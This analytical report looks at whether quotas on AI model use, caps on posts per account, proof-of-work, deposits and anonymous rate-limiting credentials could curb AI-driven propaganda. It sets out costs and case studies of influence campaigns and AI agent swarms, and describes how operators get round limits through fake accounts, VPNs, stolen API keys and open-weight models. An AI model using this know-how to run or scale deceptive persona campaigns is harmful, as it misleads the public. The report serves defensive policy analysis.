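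Quotas set to manage capacity tend to loosen as capacity grows. Willison (2025), a software developer, reported in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* that OpenAI had raised the limit for its lowest-paying GPT-5 customers from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the equivalent customers now get 1 million a minute on its flagship model. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows 2 million input tokens a minute for most models, as much as its top tier allowed in September 2025.

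### How many posts a quota allows

Take a post of 60 tokens, or about 45 words, and suppose that the model first reads 500 tokens containing its instructions and the post it is replying to. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. One post then costs

(500 × $0.10 + 60 × $0.50) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00008

or $80 for a million posts. At one post per request, the rate limit would allow 5.76 million posts a day. That would cost about $460 a day, so a customer in the lowest standard tier would reach the monthly spending limit in about 26 hours. The spending limit is therefore the one that matters, and it allows about 208,000 posts a day if the customer spreads them over a month.

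The table repeats the calculation for more expensive models, using Anthropic's prices and those on OpenAI's price list.

| Model | Cost of a million posts | Posts a day for $500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $80 | 208,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $1,600 | 10,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3,200 | 5,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $6,400 | 2,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $8,000 | 2,100 |

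Both companies halve these prices for customers who can wait for their results. A model that reasons before it writes uses more output tokens, but even with 600 extra tokens per post, a million posts from Haiku would cost less than $400.

The operator would run out of accounts long before running out of text. Publishing 208,000 posts a day on X would take more than 800 free accounts, each using its full allowance of 50 posts and 200 replies. Text is also getting cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its then-cheapest model by about 80%, to $1.20 per million output tokens. The equivalent model now costs $0.50.

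A company could set a much lower quota, but programmers would reach it first. In a worked example on Anthropic's pricing page, an hour of coding produces 15,000 output tokens, enough for 250 short posts. At that rate, a programmer uses enough tokens for 2,000 posts in an eight-hour day, and a firm with 100 programmers uses enough for 200,000. A quota that held a propagandist to 100 posts a day would cut off each programmer after 24 minutes of coding.

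A lower quota for short posts alone would also be hard to set, because an operator can ask for a hundred posts in a single answer, which is then as long as an essay or a computer program. A person or software would have to read the answer to tell which it was.

### Campaigns that need little text

The companies' reports on banned customers suggest that propagandists often need very little output. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Under its instructions, each fake account was to post 20 times a day, well within X's cap. Another user, probably in Russia, wrote articles about African politics. OpenAI found 53 articles online under the name of a scholar who does not seem to exist, many of them on real news sites.

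A third user was linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. This user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of the audience probably mattered more than the use of AI. A quota on the model would not have changed the size of that audience.

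The largest count came from a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement, who recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. If each post was 60 tokens long, they would have taken 3 million output tokens in total. That is about as many as one programmer uses in five weeks in Anthropic's example, and would cost about $4 with Haiku. The posts that OpenAI traced did not seem to come from its own models.

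These cases are not a representative sample. The companies cannot report operations they never noticed, and they don't publish the number of tokens each customer used. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it selects the most notable and novel cases, so a large but unoriginal spam operation might not appear.

OpenAI does not say that a quota stopped or exposed the operators in any of the influence campaigns described here. It began investigating the African articles after a tip from Meta. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI said that it looks for patterns in what an actor does over time instead of judging single exchanges with the model. Volume can be part of such a pattern. One of the groups in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) often asked for a specific number of short, colloquial comments,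 and one of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. A programmer might use far more tokens than this group without ever making such a request.

### Counting personas, recipients or minutes

A quota could instead count something closer to the harm, such as how many personas a customer runs, how many people its chatbot talks to, or how long it spends with each person. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes any of these in its published rate limits.

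The clearest target for a limit on personas is a commercial service described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). It ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries, each with its own persona and political leaning. Claude wrote replies and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of the content went viral, but the operator seemed to prefer long-term contact to large audiences. A maximum of five personas per customer would have hindered this service far more than any realistic limit on tokens, because an instruction to like a post takes only a few tokens.

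But game developers also create hundreds of characters, and some researchers use models to simulate people answering surveys. To exempt them, the AI company would have to find out whether the personas pose as real people online, so it would have to judge the use as well as count personas. Operators could also keep the personas out of their prompts. The Rybar user got seven tweets for different accounts to post without describing any personas.

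Limiting the number of recipients runs into a similar problem. OpenAI banned a group, very likely in Cambodia, that used a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist to draw Indonesian men into a dating scam. The scammers' records suggested they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this. An online shop's customer-service chatbot may talk to many more people, so a limit that stopped the scam would also stop the shop's chatbot. The AI company also often cannot tell who the recipients are, because it deals only with its customer's software.

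OpenAI therefore suggests that developers cap how much each of their users can do in a day, week or month, and consider offering automated social media posting only to trusted customers. This could help a company whose scheduling app attracts spammers, but it does nothing if the developer is the one spreading propaganda.

A limit on conversation time would have to be very short to prevent persuasion, since conversations of about nine minutes changed opinions in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A limit that short would interrupt tutoring and technical support. A daily limit of an hour or two might reduce people's dependence on a chatbot, which is a different harm. Developers could get around either limit. Their software usually sends the model the whole conversation with each new message, which would let the AI company measure its length, but the software could instead send a short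 summary that looks like the start of a new conversation.

### Checking who the customer is

Companies already check some customers' identities, but mostly because of what a model can do, not how much the customer uses it. OpenAI requires approval to use versions of its models for cybersecurity and legal work. In April 2025 it also began requiring organisations to have someone show a government ID to unlock certain advanced models. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for a person to collect quotas by registering many organisations.

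Extending such checks to heavy users would miss many influence campaigns, because they often don't use the model heavily. A threshold low enough to catch a customer who spends $4 on 50,000 posts would catch almost everyone. To reach the campaigns in these reports, the checks would have to cover all customers, including students and hobbyists who spend a few dollars.

Universal identity checks would have some effect. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia or China, and operators there used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get access. With the checks, they would also need to borrow or buy someone's documents. Commercial operators could find the checks easier to pass. OpenAI thinks one of the Chinese groups in its June 2026 report worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, and a company like that can set up a subsidiary abroad with genuine papers.

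Criminals can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's 2026 report describes hackers who stole customers' API keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI company would have counted that use against the victim's quota and attributed it to the victim.

### Models that run on the operator's own machines

Open-weight models are the largest gap in any inference quota. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. An operator who does this has no supplier to count the output. A single good graphics card running a small model can write 1,000 tokens a second by working on many posts at once. At that rate, it could write 1.44 million posts of 60 tokens a day, nearly seven times what Anthropic's $500 monthly limit allows with Haiku.

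As of late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the strongest commercial ones, and propagandists do not need the strongest models. The operators of DC Weekly, for example, used a commercial model from 2023. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive in conversation as a leading commercial model.

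Some propagandists appear to have switched to open-weight models already. The user associated with Chinese law enforcement wrote that teams in their province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. A propagandist who reached a usage limit could get around it just as easily.

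A government could try to count AI use through the companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. These checks could identify an operator who rents a server, but not one who runs the model on their own graphics card.

Limits on commercial models would still affect some campaigns. Both Chinese groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT to write about American technology policy, even though they could have used open-weight models, and OpenAI does not know why. But a quota tight enough to drive such users away would also stop OpenAI from observing them. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes operators in Russia who used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community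 based in Israel. By following these posts, OpenAI discovered a website that listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. If the operators had written their few posts with a model on their own computer, OpenAI would not have had this lead.

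## How much does a limit per account cost an AI swarm?

An operator who runs a language model on their own computer can write almost unlimited text, but still needs accounts to publish it. With a cap on posts per account, the operator needs more accounts to publish the same amount, so how much the cap hinders an AI swarm depends on what accounts cost and how long they last.

### Why swarms are harder to find than botnets

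In *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues defined a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, share a goal and vary their messages. The agents also adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work on several platforms. Operators of older botnets made a message visible by repeating it, using rigid scripts and schedules set by hand.

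Repetition made those botnets easier to detect, because detectors generally look for accounts whose behaviour matches more often than chance would predict. Two strangers who each post ten times a day at random moments will post in the same minute about 10 × 10 ÷ 1,440 = 0.07 times a day. Two accounts that do so ten times in one day almost certainly have something in common. Accounts in a swarm can post different text at different hours, each in the slang of the community it has joined, so they may match no more often than strangers do. They still share a goal, but so do real activists, who also tend to post in sudden bursts. Schroeder and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell swarms from activists.

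They propose continuously searching live traffic for coordination, with public audits, but no posting caps. They doubt that platforms would do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, so they suggest that advertising markets or app stores could drop platforms that refuse. Users could switch on "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. An international network of researchers and civil-society groups would publish evidence about campaigns.

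Other recommendations would make manipulation more expensive. Platforms could require stronger proof of who is behind an account, re-verify accounts periodically so that hijacked ones are less useful, and charge symbolic subscription fees. Governments and platforms could also disrupt the companies that sell fake engagement, and deny advertising revenue to content that swarms spread. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and do not think any defence can be foolproof, so they aim to raise the cost of an attack and the risk of discovery.

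### The operator's daily bill

The same standard can be applied to a posting cap. Suppose that an operator wants to publish T posts a day where each account may publish at most c. The operator needs T ÷ c accounts. If an account costs p dollars and lasts L days on average, the operator must replace a fraction 1/L of them each day, at a daily cost of

(T ÷ c) × (p ÷ L)

For 100,000 posts a day, X's old cap of 2,400 requires 42 accounts and its new cap of 50 requires 2,000.

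Most platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors openly sell codes received on numbers they control, at public prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a *Science* paper by Anton Dek and colleagues, introduced an index of the daily price of a code on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports the averages for the year to July 2025. A code cost $0.10 for X or Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Across all platforms, a code cost $0.08 with a Russian number, $0.10 with a British one and $0.26 with an American one. It cost $3.24 with an Australian number and $4.93 with a Japanese one, because SIM cards are expensive in those countries and buyers must show photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem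 Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

Account life is harder to measure. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, bought fake engagement on seven platforms and checked five weeks later which of the accounts that supplied it still existed. X had removed 82% of them, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. If an account is equally likely to disappear on any day, and a share q has gone after 35 days, the average life is

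L = −35 ÷ ln(1 − q)

or about 20 days on X and 141 on Instagram. These may be overestimates for accounts that post as often as they can. The spam accounts on X that Ichikawa and colleagues studied typically lasted only 1.8 days from first post to last.

The table gives the cost of 100,000 posts a day under different assumptions.

| Cap per day | Price of an account | Account life | Accounts needed | Cost per day |
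|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | $0.10 | 20 days | 42 | $0.21 |
| 50 | $0.10 | 20 days | 2,000 | $10 |
| 50 | $0.26 (US number) | 20 days | 2,000 | $26 |
| 50 | $4.93 (Japanese number) | 20 days | 2,000 | $493 |
| 50 | $0.10 | 1.8 days | 2,000 | $111 |
| 2,400 | $4.93 (Japanese number) | 1.8 days | 42 | $115 |

X's new cap raises the cost 48-fold, but only to $10 a day, close to the $8 that the text would cost with Anthropic's cheapest model. Expensive, short-lived accounts under the old cap cost more than cheap, longer-lived ones under the new cap. Halving the cap, doubling the price and halving the account life all raise the operator's cost equally. An honest user registers once, with a phone they already own, and keeps the account for years. A higher price for fake numbers therefore costs them nothing, but a lower cap restricts them every day. Faster removal affects them only if the platform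 mistakes them for a bot.

Differences between platforms affect the cost more than X's cap does. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also recorded prices for ready-made accounts of 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X and 71.5 on the Russian network VKontakte, where 96% of the accounts were gone after five weeks. If each platform had a cap of 50, keeping 2,000 accounts running would cost about €0.11 a day on Instagram, €1.27 on X and €132 on VKontakte, more than a thousandfold difference.

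These prices are approximate. A ready-made X account cost less than the average code needed to register one, partly because the two figures come from different sellers and countries. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider, compared with over 90% with another. A buyer who had to pay for failed attempts would spend nearly five times the listed price per successful verification with the worse provider. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reported in August that the market for resold accounts was still expanding, so a shortage is unlikely to have pushed prices up since.

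### Why a national price rise may not help

Operators can often buy accounts wherever they are cheapest. An account registered with a Russian number can post about a US election on Facebook, and most readers will not know. Japan's high prices therefore do little to protect Japanese users of Facebook or X. They matter more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other people can see the number and a foreign one looks suspicious. The Cambridge researchers found that prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence campaigns caused the rise, though a 15% increase would deter almost no one.

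In 2025, Russia banned people from registering accounts for others. Vendors stopped selling codes for Russian numbers but kept selling codes for other countries' numbers. The same year, Britain became the first country in Europe to outlaw SIM farms. British numbers had been among the cheapest, so a rise in their price would be an early sign that the law is working.

### When the cap makes no difference

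The formula treats the cap and the account life as independent, but a slower account may survive longer. Suppose that a platform catches each fake account after about K posts, however many days that takes. An account that posts c times a day then lasts K ÷ c days, and the daily cost becomes

(T ÷ c) × p ÷ (K ÷ c) = T × p ÷ K

The cap cancels out of the cost. If K is 675, the average number of posts per account in the study by Ichikawa and colleagues, 100,000 posts a day cost about $15 in accounts under either of X's caps. A lower cap would force the operator to run more accounts at once, but each would last longer.

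The cap raises costs by the full 48-fold in the table only if accounts disappear after a certain time regardless of how much they post, for example because the platform discovers where they were registered. Real detection probably depends on both time and activity, so 48-fold is an upper estimate for X's change.

A subscription fee avoids this problem if every account has to pay it. If X charged everyone $1 a month in advance, an account that lasted 20 days would cost $1.10 instead of $0.10, and the daily bill for 2,000 accounts would rise from $10 to $110. But X's current subscription is optional and gives subscribers a higher limit. If they can still post 2,400 times a day, an operator could replace the 2,000 accounts with 42 subscriptions at $10 each. Renewing those with new accounts every 20 days would cost $21 a day, so the operator's bill could not rise above that, however much free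 accounts cost.

### What a spam email earned

Commercial spammers can be sensitive to tiny costs. In 2008, computer scientists infiltrated part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to their own copy of an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, the computers they monitored tried to send almost 350 million pharmacy emails. About 83 million reached a mail server, 10,522 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, one for every 12.4 million emails attempted. The orders would have brought in $2,732, or $7.86 per million emails attempted.

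Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost just under $80 per million emails at the time, ten times what the pharmacy emails earned. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending those emails themselves, and that small increases in cost might make such campaigns unprofitable. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have come to more than this campaign earned. The researchers warned against applying their figures to other campaigns, since products and tactics differ.

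Propaganda does not have to earn anything. At the 2008 price, sending 350 million emails would have cost about $28,000, far too much for the pharmacy but little for a government that wanted to reach voters. A political operator's limit is the budget. With B dollars a day for accounts, the operator can publish

T = B × c × L ÷ p

posts a day. At $0.10 an account, a life of 20 days and a cap of 50, a budget of $1,000 a day buys ten million posts from 200,000 accounts. A tenfold rise in the price of accounts would make many commercial campaigns stop, but a political campaign with a fixed budget would shrink by 90% and continue. If the operator had been spending only a small part of the budget on accounts, it might not shrink at all.

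Raising costs could still help readers, because commercial spam can bury political news. At $0.10 each, the 734,173 accounts that Ichikawa and colleagues examined would have cost about $73,000. If all their posts had been capped at 50 a day, an account that lasted 1.8 days could have published only 90, so the same 495 million posts would have needed 5.5 million accounts, at a cost of $550,000. It is unknown whether the spammers earned enough to pay that. If they did not, a cap would have kept much of the spam out of search results, but it would not have stopped a determined propagandist.

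### Postage paid in computing time

Charging for each message instead of each account would remove the advantage of having many accounts. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed making the sender's computer do a calculation for each message instead of charging money. They thought a legal ban on junk mail would be hard to define, and they did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp.

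Under their scheme, the sender's computer must solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address. The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many at once must not reduce the work per puzzle. Their simplest example uses square roots in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division counts. A square root of 13 modulo 23 is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. With a prime number of about 300 digits in place of 23, finding a root takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes one.

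Dwork and Naor give the example of a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. If every message required solving one, a computer could send at most 8,640 messages a day. Proof of work, as this idea became known, therefore limits the sending rate without anyone counting messages or verifying identities. A thousand accounts on one computer could send no more in total than one account. Recipients could exempt people they knew, and an authority could sell legitimate bulk senders a shortcut for solving the puzzles and pass the fees on to the recipients.

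Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, including its purchase price, and they assumed the spammer wanted to earn another $1 from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return. At that price, 2,000 emails a day would bring in the $2, so the puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds per email.

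Spammers could also use other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each computer to 250 emails a day, or one every 346 seconds.

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, but some people send far more than that, and many send their email in bursts soon after switching on. Using records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that the hourly equivalents of these limits would inconvenience between 5% and 13% of legitimate users. They concluded that a workable scheme needs a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders do and what spammers can do, but they had found a gap of only four to eight times.

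Adam Back, who invented the proof-of-work system Hashcash, objected that senders might have to do the work only when contacting someone for the first time. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculation but would add many complications. John Levine, who writes about email policy, later reported on CircleID that Dwork herself had agreed that hijacked computers made the idea unusable.

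The argument from profit does not apply to a political operator, who might pay for computers without expecting to earn the money back. If each post takes 43 seconds of computing, 100,000 posts a day would keep 50 computers busy and cost $50 a day at 2004 prices. The argument from hijacked computers applies to both political and commercial operators. Someone posting from an old phone might wait several minutes per post, because slow devices take longer to solve the same puzzle.

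### Deposits that the recipient can keep

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed an "attention bond" in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*. Each recipient sets a deposit that an unknown sender must pay before a first message gets through. After reading the message, the recipient can keep the deposit or return it.

The argument for a deposit relies on the sender knowing what a message contains before the recipient does. Let s be the value to the sender of having a message read, and k the cost of sending it. Without a tax or deposit, people send whenever s is greater than k, however unwelcome the message is. A tax of t on every message raises the threshold to k + t. This stops some messages that recipients would have liked, and still lets through harmful ones for which s is greater than k + t. With a deposit of b, a sender who expects to lose it faces a threshold of k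 + b, while one who expects it back still faces roughly k.

The money also compensates recipients for their time. Loder and colleagues show that paying them sometimes works better than even a perfect spam filter, because people become willing to read messages they would otherwise have discarded.

A deposit of five cents would have been more than 6,000 times what each of Storm's pharmacy emails earned, so almost any chance of losing it would have ended the campaign. Political operators are harder to deter, because reaching a million voters would cost them only $50,000 even if every voter kept the deposit. Loder and colleagues list propaganda among the messages that senders want to send and recipients do not want, but a recipient who finds a message persuasive has little reason to keep the deposit. An AI account that passes for a sympathetic neighbour would probably get its deposit back and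 could then write to that person for free. The deposit would mainly punish crude propaganda and honest campaigners for unpopular causes, who would lose money each time they wrote to people who disagreed with them.

Hijacked computers are a problem here too. In *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, Lim (2008) argued that they might make the scheme infeasible. The owner of a hijacked computer could end up paying the deposits. On his blog, *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*, Levine predicted "a non-stop source of fraud and scams". Loder and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients would misrepresent their interests to collect deposits.

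Deposits also suit private messages better than public posts, because a public post has no single recipient to set the amount or keep the money. A platform could collect a deposit on each public post and decide when to return it, but it would then have to judge the post.

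## Can a limit follow a person without identifying them?

Fake accounts are so cheap that a cap on each account does little to stop an operator who can buy many of them. A per-identity cap would remove the benefit of buying more. The simplest way to enforce this is to check everyone's passport, but the platform would then hold a list connecting names to posts, which hackers could steal and governments could demand.

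Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on anonymous credentials, which let people prove one fact about themselves and reveal nothing else. Enforcing a limit per person requires proof only that the person has not yet used up the allowance.

### One credential, many pseudonyms

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing which one.

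1. Someone enrols with an issuer, such as a tax authority. The issuer checks that they are a real person and that it has not given them a credential before. The evidence has to trace back to something physical, such as a passport or a visit in person, so that software cannot enrol.
2. The person's phone stores the credential, and the issuer keeps as little information about the person as it can.
3. When the person opens an account on a platform, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the platform that the phone holds a valid credential without showing which one. It also sends a pseudonym, which is always the same for that person on that platform.
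4. The platform checks whether it has seen the pseudonym before. It can then refuse a second account, or allow up to three, and it can keep out someone it has suspended.
5. From time to time, the person has to prove that the credential is still theirs, or it expires.

A credential produces a different pseudonym on each platform. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can connect these pseudonyms or trace them to the person, even if the platforms and the issuer pool their records. Estonia's national identity card also uses cryptography, but it does not hide which cardholder is acting.

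A site such as X could enforce a cap without further cryptography. Everyone can already see which posts come from the same account, so the platform could allow one account per credential and limit each account's posts with an ordinary token bucket.

One person could hold several credentials, because each issuer gives a person one and Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that none of them controls who can take part online. If a platform accepted four issuers and allowed 50 posts a day per credential, one person could post 200 times a day. That is still a firm limit on each person, which X's present cap does not provide.

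### A daily supply of anonymous tokens

Counting a person's messages is harder when nothing links them to each other. An agency running a public consultation might want to accept one comment per person without recording who wrote what. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to the FCC's consultation on net neutrality. A legislature might also want to cap a person's total posts across all platforms, even though the person has a different pseudonym on each one.

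Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) designed a system for such cases in *How to Win the Clone Wars*. One of their examples was preventing a million people from playing a computer game on a single licence. An issuer gives each user a dispenser that can produce up to n anonymous tokens in each period. The dispenser refills itself when the next period starts, without contacting the issuer.

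Suppose that n is 50 and the period is a day. To post, the user's software spends one token by sending the platform three things:

- a serial number, calculated from a secret seed, the date and the token's position in the day's supply (0 to 49);
- a tag that hides the user's identity;
- a zero-knowledge proof that both come from a genuine dispenser and that the position is below 50.

The serial numbers look random, so nobody can tell that two of them came from the same person. But each dispenser has only 50 for any given day, so a 51st post has to repeat one. The platform can then refuse the post, and can also work out who sent it from the tag, which is

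E = P × m^R

P is the user's public key, the number under which the issuer registered them. The number m depends on the seed, the date and the token's position, so it is the same whenever someone reuses a token. R is a random number that the platform chooses each time.

Suppose a user's P is 7 and a token's m is 2. The first time the user spends the token, the platform picks R = 5 and receives 7 × 2^5 = 224. It cannot work out P or m from 224 alone. If the user spends the token again and the platform picks R = 3, it receives 7 × 2^3 = 56. Dividing the first tag by the second gives 4. The two values of R differ by 2, so m^2 = 4 and m = 2. The platform then finds P from 224 ÷ 2^5 = 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and modular arithmetic so that nobody can find P by trial and error.

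If several platforms sent their serial numbers to a shared database, the cap would apply to all of them together, and none would learn what the person had posted elsewhere.

The user's phone and the platform have to agree on the date. A user who could claim it was already tomorrow would get extra tokens. A dishonest platform that got a user's phone to use yesterday's date could make it repeat its tokens and reveal the user's key. Camenisch and colleagues suggest having the software check that its clock has not gone backwards.

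### Two points on a secret line

Rate-limiting nullifiers, developed for anonymous chat and similar uses, apply the same idea in a form that is easier to picture. As Rate-Limiting Nullifier's *Technical side of RLN* explains, each member of a group has a secret key, a₀. In each period, the member's software calculates a second number, a₁, by hashing the key together with the period and the name of the app. (A hash function scrambles its input into a number from which nobody can recover the input.) The software also hashes the message to get a number x. With every message, it publishes x and

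y = a₁ × x + a₀

This is the equation of a straight line with slope a₁ that crosses the vertical axis at a₀, so each message reveals one point on the line. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the point is on the line and that the key belongs to a registered member.

Suppose the limit is one message a day, a member's key is 37 and today's slope is 5. The first message hashes to 4, so y = 5 × 4 + 37 = 57, and everyone sees the point (4, 57). That point also fits a key of 17 with a slope of 10, or a key of 1 with a slope of 14, so it does not reveal the key.

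If the member sends a second message today and it hashes to 9, y is 5 × 9 + 37 = 82. Only one line passes through both points, so anyone can calculate its slope, (82 − 57) ÷ (9 − 4) = 5, and then the key, 57 − 5 × 4 = 37. A message sent tomorrow would be on a different line, because the slope changes each day.

A counter allows higher limits. With a limit of two, the software numbers the day's messages 0 and 1 and includes the number in the hash, which gives each message its own slope. If the slope for message 1 is 6, the second point is (9, 91), and combining it with (4, 57) gives a wrong key of 29.8. But a third message must reuse one of the two numbers, which puts a second point on one of the lines and reveals the key. With a limit of 50, this would happen at the 51st message.

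Checking every pair of messages for a shared line would be slow, so the software also publishes a hash of the slope, called the nullifier. Two messages with the same nullifier are on the same line. The calculation includes the app's name. PSE's *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)* explains that without it, someone who had broken no rule could reveal two points on one line by posting in two apps in the same period.

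Members usually put down a deposit when they register, and anyone who recovers a member's key can take the deposit and remove that member. According to Vac's *rln v1*, a specification of an early version, the deposit helps prevent Sybil attacks. The nullifier itself limits only each key, so for the limit to follow people, the group would have to admit only one key per personhood credential.

### When one message too many exposes everything

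Revealing the key is a harsh penalty for exceeding a posting limit. Anyone who has the key can recalculate the member's nullifiers for every earlier day and so find everything the member has posted in the app. Properly working software would stop at the limit, but a phone restored from an old backup might reuse a number by accident.

Camenisch and colleagues foresaw this problem and offered a version that keeps users anonymous unless they reuse more than a set number of tokens. Their optional extension lets the issuer trace all of a cheater's tokens, so a platform used by political dissidents should leave it out.

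*STAR* (2026) drops the penalty. The user's phone sends its identity, the period and a counter in encrypted form to secure hardware, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The hardware hashes these together and returns the result as a token. The service accepts each token only once, so it refuses a message that reuses a counter. But users have to trust the manufacturer's promise that the hardware is sealed.

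### Standards work in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on anonymous tokens, Privacy Pass. The group's main attempt at a rate limit was Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, or ARC. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, by Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez of Apple and Cloudflare (2026), describes a credential that a person can use up to a fixed number of times without anyone being able to connect one use to another.

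The group abandoned ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the record attached to Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the group had been unable to develop an attractive version whose uses would stay unlinkable once quantum computers arrive. In *Late binding with PQ privacy*, Patton (2026) thinks they could arrive as early as 2029. A quantum computer could forge new tokens of the simpler kind that Privacy Pass already has, but it could not link old ones to the people who received them. A posting limit needs the same guarantee, because a government could store today's records and try to link them to people once it has a quantum computer.

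*Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) proposes a limited-use credential designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its security is based on lattice problems, which most cryptographers expect to remain hard for quantum computers.

Another proposal, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), from Google and Cloudflare, describes a credential that holds, for example, 100 credits. Spending a credit cancels the credential, and the service returns a new one with 99 credits that it cannot link to the old one. If two people share copies of a credential, the service accepts only the first copy used. The service can also end an abusive user's session by not returning a new credential, without learning who they are.

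The proposal lists access to AI models as a possible use, which would let an AI company enforce an inference quota without keeping a record of what each customer asked. The same organisation must issue and accept the credits, so X could not accept credits issued by a government, though it could issue its own to anyone who showed a personhood credential. In February 2026 the proposal was an individual submission that the IETF had not adopted.

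### Proof of personhood in use

The largest system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which confirms that each user is a distinct person by scanning their irises with a device called an Orb. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company that developed World. Several researchers behind the personhood credentials paper worked at OpenAI, though the paper does not endorse World or any other system.

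World had verified 10 million people by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*. Eightco (2026), an investor in World, reported more than 18 million by July 2026. It also reported that 39 million people had joined in total, but more than half of them had not been to an Orb. Members had used 475 million proofs since the launch three years earlier, or about 26 for each verified person. That is enough for occasional website sign-ups, but far fewer than a cap would need if every post required a proof.

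Few of these people live where a US law would apply. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put the number in North America at about 1.1 million, well under 1% of the population. A platform that required World ID for posting there would lose almost everyone. Governments may reach large numbers more easily because they already issue passports and driving licences. British Columbia, in Canada, issues something similar to a personhood credential.

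Nullifiers have attracted interest mainly from cryptocurrency projects. *Rate Limiting Nullifiers (RLN) Explained* (Lipska, 2026) describes how the Status Network blockchain uses them to limit each account's free transactions. No large social media platform limits posts this way.

### People without a credential

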